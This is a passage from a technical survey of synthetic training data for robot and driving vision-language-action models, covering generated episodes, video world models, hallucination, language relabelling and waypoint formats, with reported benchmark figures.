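|---|---|---|
| Fold a lunch box and put it in the sink | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Put a knife in a basket | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| Throw away a can | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| Store a bag in the fridge | 46.7% | 13.3% |
| Pour from a teapot | 45.0% | 5.0% |
| Average | 54.8% | 15.7% |

The percentages are the share of subtasks completed, an easier standard than full success on a trial. Fine-tuning on the single real demonstration scored 0% on every task. The large drop in the last column suggests that new layouts alone are not enough if every episode approaches the object in the same way.

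*WANDA* (Guo, Li and Shi), which describes the released dataset, reports the 54.8% and a win over 50 teleoperated demonstrations in the same sentence, but the win comes from a simulated household task. On that task, the policy trained on WANDA's episodes scored 16.67 out of 100 for progress, beating policies trained on 20 and 50 demonstrations. Guo and colleagues claim no win over the policy trained on 200. On three shorter simulated tasks, training on WANDA roughly matched training on 40 to 60 demonstrations, with 75.6% success for WANDA and 78.0% for the demonstrations. Nobody has reported how many real demonstrations it would take to match WANDA on the real robot.

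WANDA can also place the task in a new room that a generator called Marble builds from one photograph. Policies trained this way made progress in three real rooms where a policy trained only on the original scene scored close to zero. But the photographs were of those same three rooms, so the test doesn't show how the policies would do in a room that wasn't photographed.

WANDA's rendering takes about three GPU-hours per hour of data. People occasionally have to step in because reconstruction errors carry over into the planning. WANDA also can't model cloth or liquids, so in the pouring task it replays the teapot's motion and leaves out the water.

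In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs, the company behind Marble, describes rebuilding a real task as an interactive simulation and then varying its objects, clutter, physics and cameras. The company says that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on real robots, but it is reporting early results on its own product. It also acknowledges that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain. Both are hard to estimate from video.

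### Turning human hands into grippers

The large collections of human video show hands rather than grippers. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts first-person video into episodes for 15 kinds of robot arm.

The conversion starts from 21 tracked points on the hand. A gripper has two fingers, so the software blends the tips of the index and middle fingers into one virtual fingertip:

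$$p_{\text{vf}} = 0.7\,p_{\text{index}} + 0.3\,p_{\text{middle}}$$

The gripper's centre goes halfway between this point and the tip of the thumb, and the gripper opens to the distance between them. If the index fingertip is 8 cm from the thumb and the middle fingertip lies 1 cm further along the same line, the gripper opens to 8.3 cm. The line from thumb to fingertip and the direction from the wrist together determine the gripper's orientation. People work faster than teleoperated robots, so the researchers slow the motion by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the source.

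The video contains no robot, so the software must also choose where to place one. It tries a grid of positions and keeps the one from which the arm can reach the most points on the path. It then erases the person's arms, fills in the background, and draws the robot in their place, using depth estimates to hide any part of the robot that should be behind an object. Filters remove impossible joint positions, self-collisions and sudden jumps, and a vision-language model checks that the robot still appears to do what the person did.

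About 1,940 hours of human video became 18,561 hours of robot data. Most of the increase comes from drawing different robot arms over the same movements.

To test the data, Wang, Lin and colleagues pre-trained a VLA on different mixtures and fine-tuned each version on the same simulated demonstrations. Every version saw the same number of training samples, so converted episodes took the place of robot episodes rather than adding to them. The success rates below are all from simulation:

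| Converted to robot data | RoboTwin, standard | RoboTwin, randomised | EBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 62.2% | 50.9% | 39.6% |
| 1:3 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 1:1 | 68.1% | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| 3:1 | 64.1% | 49.2% | 51.7% |

An equal mixture of robot data and converted human video did best on both versions of RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark, although the gain under randomised conditions was only 2.6 points. On EBench, a larger share of converted data worked better, possibly because the benchmark's camera is higher and closer to a person's eye level. Pre-training on converted data alone reached 33.5% on randomised RoboTwin, well below robot data alone. The best ratio therefore depends on the benchmark, and converted video looks like a supplement to robot data.

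Drawing more arms also has limits. Although the 15 arms include the Franka Panda, the success rate on a simulated Panda was 7.0% with robot data only and 5.3% with the equal mixture.

For the real-robot tests, the researchers combined 20 teleoperated demonstrations per task with about seven minutes of converted video per scene, showing people handling the objects. Together with the mixed pre-training, this gave the best result on all five tasks, beating the robot-only version by 14 points at putting blocks in a drawer and by 13 at inserting a screw.

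### Force and touch

A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. If a thumb and finger hold a mug handle 2 cm thick, the conversion to gripper commands sets the gripper's opening to about 2 cm. A real gripper that stops there touches the handle without squeezing it, so it fails to lift the mug. The conversion also discards finer finger movements, such as rolling a screw between the fingertips.

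Recording on a robot solves only part of this, because positions and images don't capture contact forces either. In their data survey, Wang and colleagues describe RH20T, a real-robot dataset with force, touch and sound, as useful for tasks where vision may not be enough. Copying these signals to a new layout would also be a problem, because the forces change with an object's weight and friction. Mandlekar and colleagues did not test MimicGen on objects whose friction differed from the original.

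### A few people's habits, copied many times

Generated episodes also repeat the habits of whoever recorded the originals, and filtering can leave a dataset dominated by a few demonstrations. In one gear-assembly dataset, more than 850 of the 1,000 episodes came from three of the ten demonstrations. MimicGen had tried all ten about equally often, but attempts based on those three succeeded more often at new positions. In WANDA, every episode of a task repeats one person's way of handling the object.

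Converting human video into robot trajectories also multiplies each movement, though it starts with many more people. *PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA partly on 896,832 trajectories made from 74,813 human demonstrations by rendering each one with up to 12 different robot arms.

How much the original demonstrations matter seems to depend on the task. When Mandlekar and colleagues generated data from less skilled operators, success rates changed by at most 14 points. Using 200 original demonstrations instead of ten changed them by 2 to 21 points. With a single demonstration, the success rate fell sharply on one task and hardly changed on another. These comparisons measured only whether the task succeeded. If the one demonstrator always carried the mug within a centimetre of the glass, hundreds of copies would teach the policy to do the same, and the success rate would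 not drop until the glass was slightly closer.

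## Generating episodes with video models

Unlike methods that copy existing demonstrations, a video model can generate episodes of tasks that nobody has demonstrated on the robot, because it has learned from internet footage what pouring, wiping and folding look like.

### DreamGen's four steps

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) describes a four-step pipeline, which NVIDIA also offers to developers as GR00T-Dreams. The first step adapts a general video model, usually WAN2.1, to the robot by fine-tuning it on teleoperated episodes. For the GR1 humanoid, these were 2,884 pick-and-place episodes from a single lab. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights so that the model would keep what it had learned from the internet.

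In the second step, a person photographs the scene and writes an instruction, such as "water the flowers", and the model generates the video that follows. Moving the object between photographs gives varied episodes. If the robot has several cameras, the model generates all the views as tiles of one picture.

The third step infers the actions, since the video contains only images. The fourth step trains a policy on the resulting episodes, either alone or mixed in equal parts with real ones.

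### From frames to actions

The third step usually relies on an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which can be written as a function of two frames:

$$\hat{a}_{t:t+H} = f(o_t,\, o_{t+H})$$

Here $o_t$ and $o_{t+H}$ are frames $H$ steps apart, and $\hat{a}_{t:t+H}$ is the inferred action chunk. If the gripper is 20 cm from the mug in the first frame and 14 cm away in the second, the IDM should return commands that move it 6 cm closer. Jang and colleagues trained theirs on real episodes, where the actions are known, and then applied it to the generated video, advancing one frame at a time. They gave it no instruction so that it would learn only how the robot moves.

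As with video of human hands, the frames don't show how hard the fingers press. An IDM also needs recordings of the same robot with known actions. Latent actions avoid this requirement. A latent action model compresses the change between two frames one second apart into a short list of numbers, from which a decoder must reconstruct the later frame. Because this requires no joint commands, the model can learn from almost any video. Jang and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of footage of real robots, simulated robots and people. But motors can't execute latent actions, so the policy still needs some real episodes to learn how the numbers relate to its own joints. In simulation, IDM labels and latent actions helped about equally. The researchers used the IDM for their remaining experiments because it allows training on generated episodes alone.

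Neither method supplies proprioception, since no physical joint moved. Copying the inferred commands into the proprioception field would be slightly inaccurate, because an arm told to turn to 30 degrees may reach only 28. Jang and colleagues fill the field with zeros, as RoboCurate does, and report that this did no harm in preliminary experiments. In a mixed dataset, the zeros also distinguish generated episodes from real ones. NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1 treats the two kinds of episode as if they came from different robots, with separate networks for encoding and decoding the actions. Jang and colleagues suspect this is why it gained more from generated episodes than the two other policies they tried.

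### New tasks, new behaviours and new rooms

The first experiments added generated episodes to tasks that already had a few real ones. The scores below are for GR00T N1 on real robots, and some tasks give partial credit:

| Robot | Few real episodes | Few real plus generated | All real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
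| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

"Few" means about 10 episodes per task (25 for folding), and "all" means 100, or 40 to 50 for the SO-100. On the GR1 and the Franka, adding 100 to 300 generated episodes per task made up less than half of the difference between "few" and "all". The tasks included folding towels and wiping up liquid, which are hard to simulate well.

The researchers then generated 50 episodes for each of 14 tasks that the robot had never performed, such as ironing a shirt or hitting a tambourine, and trained the policy only on these episodes. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the pick-and-place episodes. The lower score is above zero partly because picking up the object earned half marks on some tasks. The new policy's scores ranged from 10% for closing a lunch box to 95% for watering flowers, with ten trials per task.

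In rooms where nobody had teleoperated the robot, the average over 13 tasks rose from 0% to 28.5%. As with WANDA, the first frames came from the same rooms as the tests, so the result covers only rooms that someone has already photographed.

For tasks a simulator can already do, generating episodes with a video model takes more compute than simulating them. Jang and colleagues generated 240,000 episodes for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, in 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 minutes of GPU time per episode. MolmoBot-Data took roughly 14 seconds per episode on different hardware. A policy trained only on the generated episodes succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for one trained on 720 simulator episodes and 32.1% for one trained on 2,400. Adding the generated episodes to 7,200 simulator episodes raised success from 49.6% to 57.6%.

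### Generating video and actions together

An IDM can infer the wrong actions from a correct video. *VAG* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the video and actions together, using a separate branch of the model for each. Both branches start from noise and remove it in 35 matching steps. At each step, the action branch receives a summary of the partly denoised video. The model produces about nine seconds of video with an action for every frame.

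When replayed in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, VAG's actions completed the task in 62% of cases. Actions that two separate networks extracted from VAG's videos succeeded in 54% and 25% of cases. Neither network was DreamGen's IDM, so the result doesn't show that VAG would beat DreamGen.

The video branch also passes little information to the action branch. The summary averages the video over space and time, which leaves 16 numbers to describe the whole clip. The action branch sends nothing back to the video branch, and Lang and colleagues list adding that path as future work.

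After training on VAG's generated episodes and then on 20 real ones, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 trials on a real robot, compared with 7 of 20 without the generated episodes. Chance could easily produce that gap. VAG had also learned from 131 other real episodes, which the comparison policy never received. Training π0.5 directly on those 131 would have been a fairer test of whether generating episodes was worthwhile.

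### How generated episodes go wrong

When Jang and colleagues replayed inferred actions in a simulated copy of the GR1, they traced most failures to the video rather than the inverse dynamics model. One common fault is that the video shows the wrong task. People judged that WAN2.1, after adaptation, followed about three quarters of the instructions for new behaviours, and that Hunyuan, also adapted, followed about 15%. If a clip labelled "close the lunch box" shows the robot nudging the box aside, the policy learns to nudge the box when asked to close it. Filters such as RoboCurate and VeriTouch try to remove faulty episodes before training.

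Other faults build up over the length of a clip. Video models often generate long clips in chunks, each continuing from the last frames of the one before. If a mug's handle merges with the gripper in one chunk, the next chunk starts from a mug with no handle. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in models that predict video from a robot's actions. Its own model's visual error, on a scale where identical frames score zero, roughly doubled from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. Without its safeguards against drift, the model also lost objects in long clips.

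The hardest fault to notice in a generated video is an outcome that looks right but is physically wrong. In one reported example, the video shows a successful grasp, but the same actions fail on the real robot.

### Hallucination as a gap in the data

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will see next, often as video. It hallucinates when its output looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the main cause is missing training data.

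They tested this in simulation, where the true outcome is always available. Their dataset has 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. On 200 of the tasks they trained a world model with 350 million parameters that predicts the next frame from past frames and an action. It works in three stages: an encoder compresses each frame into a code, a second network predicts the next code, and a decoder turns that code back into an image. They found a typical fault for each part of the process, and a warning sign that needs no knowledge of the true outcome:

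| Fault | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one | a new maze appears with the walls of an old one | the predicted code changes when decoded and encoded again |
| The prediction hardly depends on the action | shuffling the actions barely affects the error | the prediction keeps shifting during the last denoising steps |
| The scene departs from physics over several steps | the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point | different random noise gives different futures |

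The first warning sign, for instance, is

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - E(D(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted code, $D$ the decoder and $E$ the encoder. Hansen and Wang divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, since fast scenes raise all of them. On 9,000 unseen clips from the training tasks, every measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual prediction error.

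To test whether missing data causes the errors or only correlates with them, they also changed how they sampled the training data. The original training drew frames at random, which favoured tasks with long episodes. Drawing equally from every task reduced all three warning signs a little and made the model more responsive to actions.

They then collected 50 new episodes for each of the ten tasks they had held back. They used the model to plan actions and scored the results from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.276 before training on the new episodes. Training on episodes from experts or from people playing freely raised the score to 0.362, and training on episodes chosen because the first warning sign was high raised it to 0.325. Training on random movements lowered it to 0.228, so the added data has to cover situations that matter for the task. Each score averages only three attempts per task.

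How far this carries over to DreamGen is uncertain. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for real robots or for models with billions of parameters. Their encoder reproduced unfamiliar scenes badly, but WAN2.1's encoder, trained on far more video, reproduced them as well as familiar ones. Scenes redrawn from memory may therefore be less of a problem for large video models, though footage of any particular robot touching things is still scarce.

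### Why good-looking video is not enough

A gripper that closes 1 cm too far to the left may push a mug over instead of lifting it. A world model's video can be sharp and smooth even if it does not reflect such differences. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) proposes a training method called Action Effect Matching (AFFECT) to make the video depend correctly on the action.

The researchers let a robot handle objects freely, added random noise to its commands and recorded both the noise and the outcome. AFFECT then compares how the real and the generated videos respond to the noise. In the simplest case, suppose that a real mug slides $\beta$ cm further for each extra centimetre of push, and the generated mug slides $\hat{\beta}$ cm further. The added penalty is proportional to

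$$(\beta - \hat{\beta})^2$$

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\hat{\beta} = 0.1$, the generated mug barely reacts and the penalty is large. The method would also detect a generated mug that moves left whenever the real one moves right, an error that a comparison of average positions could miss.

To test whether more realistic video meant more accurate outcomes, the researchers ran several policies on real robots and inside each world model, then correlated the success rates. They measured realism with FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when the two are more alike. On ALOHA-2, a two-armed robot, the model with the most realistic video had an FVD of 183 but a correlation of only 0.325. A different model trained with AFFECT had a worse FVD, 257, but a higher correlation, 0.694. Adding AFFECT to the first model raised its correlation to 0.490 and left its FVD almost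 unchanged at 188.

### Reinforcement learning inside a world model

A world model that takes actions as input can also replace the simulator in reinforcement learning. The policy outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to output the next chunk. At the end, a network called a reward model classifies the generated images as success or failure. These episodes need no IDM because the policy supplies the actions before the frames are generated, but the outcome may be wrong.

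That is a serious problem, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose the world model shows the mug rising whenever the fingers close near the handle. A policy that closes them 2 cm short gets the full reward, and further training makes the mistake more frequent. Many groups use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

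$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is its standard deviation. The policy becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive $A_i$. If seven attempts earn 0 and one false success earns 1, $A_i$ is about +2.5 for the false success and about −0.35 for each of the others, so the world model's error largely determines the update.

WoVR tries to limit the effect of world-model errors in three ways. Its world model always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some generated episodes start just before where the policy tends to fail, so that fewer generated frames come before the decisive contact. Halfway through training, the researchers run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the resulting episodes, because the policy now makes movements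 that the original data didn't contain.

In LIBERO, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues began with a VLA trained on one demonstration per task, and gave each method 2,500 episodes from the actual benchmark for every ten tasks:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% |

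On real robots, with 30 trials per task, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the less precise AgileX Piper.

The learning curves also show why retraining matters. Before retraining, success inside the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. On two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the complete method reached 82.5% success, compared with 50.0% for the starting policy. Success was 77.5% when the same number of episodes were all collected with the starting policy, and 79.7% when always starting from the first frame, so each variant kept most of the improvement.

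Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward for suspicious video. They train a network to give each eight-frame chunk a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. Its training targets come from comparing generated chunks with recordings of the same actions, using image similarity, depth, motion and picture quality. The reward becomes

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

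where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $H = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, a reward of 1 falls to 0.85.

Across three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the retraining step. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each group based on how well it worked there, which favours their method. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, their policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, the WoVR policy in 29 and the starting policy in 27.

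Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, cutting a false success's reward from 1 to 0.85 leaves $A_i$ unchanged if it is the only success in its group. The penalty has an effect only when the group contains other successes. The score $H$ can also miss the most important errors, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee physical validity. A clean, steady video of a gripper lifting a mug that it would have missed in reality may receive a low $H$ and keep nearly all of its reward.

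## Language and waypoint labels

An episode with accurate images and actions can still teach the wrong behaviour if its instruction is wrong, because the policy learns to connect the images and actions to that instruction. Software writes most of the instructions because there are too many synthetic episodes for people to describe each one. The software often adds waypoints too, and some recent datasets include a sentence of reasoning for each movement.

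### Instructions from templates

A simulator keeps a name for every object in the scene, so the simplest way to write an instruction is to insert those names into a fixed sentence. In the mug episode, "put the {object} in the {target}" becomes "put the mug in the sink". In *MiniVLA-Nav v1*, Al-Bustami and Kwon (2026) wrote 18 templates of this kind, such as "Approach the {object}", for a wheeled robot that drives up to objects, and kept another 12 with different wording for testing.

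A template can only use what the simulator records. Some of Al-Bustami and Kwon's templates have a slot for the object's colour, but they left those templates out because their scene files didn't provide colours in a usable form. If a counter held a red mug and a blue one, episodes with either mug would get the same instruction, and the policy couldn't learn from those episodes which one "the blue mug" refers to.

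### Paraphrases and relabelling

A language model can reword an instruction so that the policy doesn't depend on one phrasing. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the first image as well as the instruction, so that it could mention visible properties and positions. For the mug episode, it might write "move the cup next to the glass into the sink". But a model might also write "wash the mug", and the policy would learn that washing means leaving a mug in the sink.

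For relabelling, a vision-language model is given the video of the whole episode and describes what happened, which may differ from the original instruction. If the robot failed its original task but set the mug down next to the sink, the label "put the mug beside the sink" makes the episode a correct example of another task.

Kuramshin and colleagues use relabelling to cut long episodes into short ones. Gemini first lists the subtasks, then watches the video and gives each one a start and end time. The mug episode might be split like this:

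| Steps | New instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | grasp the mug |
| 90 to 120 | lift the mug |
| 120 to 225 | move the mug to the sink |
| 225 to 300 | place the mug in the sink |

The times in their printed example are whole seconds, and one second is 15 steps of the mug episode. If the first segment ended a second early, at step 75, the gripper would not have reached the handle. The policy would learn to respond to "grasp the mug" by stopping short of it with open fingers.

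The language labels can also be wrong. One worked example in the researchers' prompt has the task "Put the white mug on the left plate", but its subtasks name the right plate. If the mug went on the right plate, a policy trained on the original instruction would learn to go right when told to go left. This mistake is easy to make because left and right swap when the camera faces the robot.

To measure the benefit, Kuramshin and colleagues relabelled 570 demonstrations from LIBERO and fine-tuned two robot policies, π0-FAST and Octo. The success rates below are percentages, all from simulation:

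| Test | π0-FAST, original data | plus subtasks | plus reworded subtasks | Octo, original data | plus subtasks | plus reworded subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, new wording | 47 | 77 | 67 | 82 | 76 | 91 |
| One goal, new scene | 28 | 31 | 34 | 7 | 27 | 22 |
| Two goals, new scene | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the episodes helped Octo in new scenes. The evidence for paraphrases is weaker, because π0-FAST handled new wording best when trained without them. Neither splitting nor paraphrasing helped a policy complete both halves of a two-goal task in a new scene. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because standard errors reach 20 points and the researchers chose which training checkpoint to evaluate based on test performance.

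Short labels also leave out how the robot did the task. The label "Put the mug in the sink" applies whichever side the robot grasps the mug from and whichever side of the glass it passes. *Qwen-VLA* used a vision-language model to write step-by-step captions for about 48,000 episodes, including where the gripper touched the object and which way it turned. People then reviewed and corrected the captions, which would not be practical for millions of them.

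### Training on words and actions alone

The Qwen team uses its 7.2 million image-free trajectories for a first stage of training, along with real recordings whose images it leaves out. It tested several mixtures, keeping the later training the same, on a simulated WidowX arm, which is not one of the six arms in the synthetic data:

| Data in the first stage | Success |
|---|---|
| No first stage | 60.9% |
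| Real only | 51.0% |
| Synthetic only | 64.1% |
| About 20% synthetic, 80% real | 71.1% |

Training on real recordings alone gave worse results than skipping the stage. The Qwen team attributes the success of mixing synthetic and real data to the synthetic data covering more kinds of instruction and the real data keeping the movements physically plausible.

The 71.1% also comes from the best of many settings. Mixing other amounts of noise into the actions gave between 59.4% and 65.4%, and training for 40,000 steps instead of 2,000 gave 60.4%. A poorly tuned first stage therefore brings no improvement. In one comparison, including the images lowered success from 60.4% to 57.6%, which the team attributes to the network relying on the picture instead of the words.

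*LA4VLA* (2026) obtains similar training data by cutting existing demonstrations into short segments, each with one simple instruction.

### Three kinds of waypoint

The format of a waypoint depends on what is moving. A gripper needs a 3D position and an orientation. A robot on a flat floor needs only a displacement and a change of heading, which *Qwen-VLA* writes as $(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta\theta)$. A car's waypoints are usually its future positions at fixed time steps.

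*Robostral Navigate* (2026) describes a navigation model from the company Mistral that adds a second way to specify a ground waypoint. When the destination is in view, the model gives its pixel coordinates in the camera image as well as the displacement. When the robot has to turn around first, the model gives only the displacement.

In the examples below, $x$ points forward and $y$ points left. The car is driving at 10 metres per second around a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres.

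| | Gripper | Mobile robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate frame | the robot's base | the robot's position and heading at the latest image | the car's current position and heading |
| Units | metres, plus four numbers for orientation | metres and radians | metres |
| Time step | none, the points only have an order | 2 s in *Robostral Navigate* | 0.5 s in this example |
| Example | mug handle at (0.50, 0.26, 0.05) | 2 m straight ahead: (2.0, 0, 0) | (5.0, 0.1), (10.0, 0.5), (14.9, 1.1) |

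### Mistakes of frame, scale and timing

A simulator usually stores a robot's position relative to the building. Converting the next position $(X', Y')$ into a displacement from the robot's current position $(X, Y)$ and heading $\theta$ requires a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}X'-X\\ Y'-Y\end{pmatrix}$$

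Suppose the robot is at (2, 1), facing along the building's $Y$ axis ($\theta$ = 90°), and moves to (2, 3). The formula gives (2, 0), which is 2 metres straight ahead. Without the rotation, the label would be (0, 2), which is 2 metres to the left. The robot would end up 2.8 metres from where it should be and could hit a wall.

The four orientation numbers form a quaternion, and programs differ in whether they put its scalar part first or last. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* puts it first, so "no rotation" is (1, 0, 0, 0). A program that puts it last reads the same numbers as a half turn about the $x$ axis, so a gripper that should point down at the mug would point at the ceiling.

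Units can vary even within one dataset. In *MiniVLA-Nav v1*, the office scene uses centimetres and the other three scenes use metres. Software that assumed metres throughout would read the average office path as 266 metres long instead of 2.66 metres.

Rescaling can hide the same problem. *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026) adds 117,048 instructions to 39,016 existing robot trajectories and divides every displacement by the average step size of its source dataset. A value of 1 might mean 25 cm for a slow indoor robot and 1 metre for an off-road vehicle, so the robot that executes the policy has to multiply by the right factor.

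Timing mistakes matter most for cars. The car in the table covers 5 metres per 0.5-second time step. If the training software assumes 0.4-second steps, the same points imply a speed of 12.5 metres per second instead of 10, which is 25% too fast. If the labels lag the images by one step, the car starts its turn 5 metres late.

A correct waypoint can also go out of date because the robot keeps moving while Robostral Navigate computes it. If the robot turns 10 degrees in that time, a waypoint 3 metres away is off by 52 cm when read in the new camera frame. The system therefore gives a second, smaller network the waypoint, the image it refers to and the current image.

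### What waypoints save and what they omit

Each waypoint in the mug episode needs eight numbers (three for position, four for orientation and one for the gripper opening), so the whole task takes 40 numbers instead of 2,400. These numbers don't depend on the arm's joints, so a different arm could use the same waypoints if it could reach them.

In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) use this to train a model entirely on synthetic examples. They produced 10,000 examples by rendering random scenes and having a large model write an instruction and a plan for each. They then trained a smaller model on these examples to write plans made of simple commands, such as moving the gripper to a pose or closing it. The poses for approaching and lifting an object are the object's pose plus a vertical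 offset. The plan refers to the object by name, so it remains valid if someone moves the object, provided that a separate vision system keeps the object's position up to date. The method worked on two real arms, a Franka Panda and a UR5e.

Marking ground waypoints as points in the image also makes them usable across different robots. *Robostral Navigate* describes using the same network weights on two very different mobile robots, changing only the low-level controller. To prepare the model for different robots, the training data varied the robot's height from 0.4 to 1.8 metres, as well as its width and camera angle.

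Waypoints leave out details that something else has to supply. In the mug episode, they don't specify how hard to squeeze the handle, how fast to carry a full mug, or what route to take from the counter to the sink to avoid the glass.

### Synthetic navigation data

Early navigation datasets were small. Room-to-Room (R2R), the best known, has about 22,000 samples, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). *NVSim* (2025) explains that simulators for such datasets often restricted the robot to a network of fixed viewpoints in scanned buildings, so it never had to steer around obstacles such as chairs. In 2023, ScaleVLN used automatic labelling to generate 4.9 million pairs of instructions and paths in more than 1,200 scanned buildings.

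*MiniVLA-Nav v1* has only 1,174 episodes, but it records continuous steering and speed 60 times a second. A simple formula serves as the demonstrator. It steers toward the target's position in the image and sets the speed to

$$v = 0.7\,(d - 1)$$

in metres per second, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres and the speed stays between 0 and 1. The robot drives at full speed from 3 metres away, slows to 0.35 metres per second at 1.5 metres, and comes to rest about 1 metre from the target.

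Success also requires stopping within 1 metre of the goal, and the episodes end 0.967 metres away on average. A policy that imitated them almost perfectly but stopped 4 cm too soon would usually fail. The demonstrator failed roughly half its attempts in the hospital and the large warehouse, where it got stuck in narrow corridors. Al-Bustami and Kwon kept only the successes and acknowledge that these favour unobstructed routes. They had not yet published results for a trained policy.

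Mistral's dataset is far larger, with about 2.4 million trajectories in 350,000 simulated scenes. The model trained on it stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 77.4% of episodes on R2R-CE, a version of R2R with continuous movement, compared with 66.9% for the best earlier model using a single camera. In these tests, the simulator's pathfinder drove the robot from one waypoint to the next, so the 77.4% measures how well the model chose waypoints, not how well it could follow them.

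Shortest-path demonstrations don't show a robot searching or turning back from the wrong room. Mistral's researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the trained model did not reliably complete, and this raised the success rate by about 4%.

Other datasets vary the language more. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes over 10 million generated samples, split almost evenly among instructions that describe a route, name an object, or express a need. An instruction that names an object might ask for a mug, while one that expresses a need might just mention that someone is thirsty. Instructions range from 1 to 581 words, although no path is longer than 86 metres. The longest instructions may be generation errors rather than useful variety.

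### Driving models

Driving simulators can supply both future positions and language, since a program controls the car and can read the state of the traffic. SimLingo, a 2025 model trained in the CARLA simulator, predicts two sets of waypoints. Points at fixed time intervals set the speed, while points at fixed distances along the road set the steering. Its training data also pairs the same scene with several instructions, each with a different path, which discourages the model from ignoring the instructions.

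NVIDIA's Alpamayo models instead learn from real driving, but automatic labelling produces much of their training text. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA combined large-scale automatic labelling with human checks to write "Chain of Causation" text, which links driving decisions to their causes. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to make the model's reasoning consistent with its driving.

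*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests Alpamayo 1.5, which receives the car's recent path and images from four cameras at half-second intervals. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how an Alpamayo model first writes its reasoning, and a second network then produces acceleration and curvature values, which software converts into future positions. A small error in curvature causes a position error that grows along the path. On the bend in the earlier example, the car moves about 4.5 metres sideways in three seconds, so a curvature 10% too low would leave it about 45 cm from its intended position.

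### Reasoning text stored beside actions

Datasets for robot arms and mobile robots have also started to include reasoning. *VLingNav* (2026) pairs 2.9 million navigation records with step-by-step reasoning. *Echo Foundry*, a commercial dataset of 10,133 simulated robot-arm episodes, includes a sentence for every frame, computed from the simulator's state, such as "Lowering the white flask onto the green cube's top center, 215 mm to go." The distance comes from the same record as the action, so anyone can check it, unlike a caption that a vision-language model generated from the video.

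A policy trained on correct sentences may still not act on the sentences it writes. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a policy's written plan and the outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap". For example, a policy might write "carry the mug around the glass" and then knock the glass over.

Text and action can also agree without the text influencing the action, because the policy derives both from the same images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLADriveBench* by replacing a driving model's reasoning with other text while keeping the images and other inputs unchanged. When they used the same procedure to reinsert the model's own text, its path didn't change at all, so the procedure itself had no effect.

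They first checked how often the text and the action agreed. ORION, a model trained on CARLA data, scored between 74% and 100% across all scenarios and distances. Alpamayo 1.5 scored as low as 13% when approaching a stopped car, partly because it slowed early and kept generating instructions to brake when it was already moving very slowly.

Replacing the text gave the opposite ranking. The researchers took a passage that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another drive:

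| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter predicted path | Average change after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

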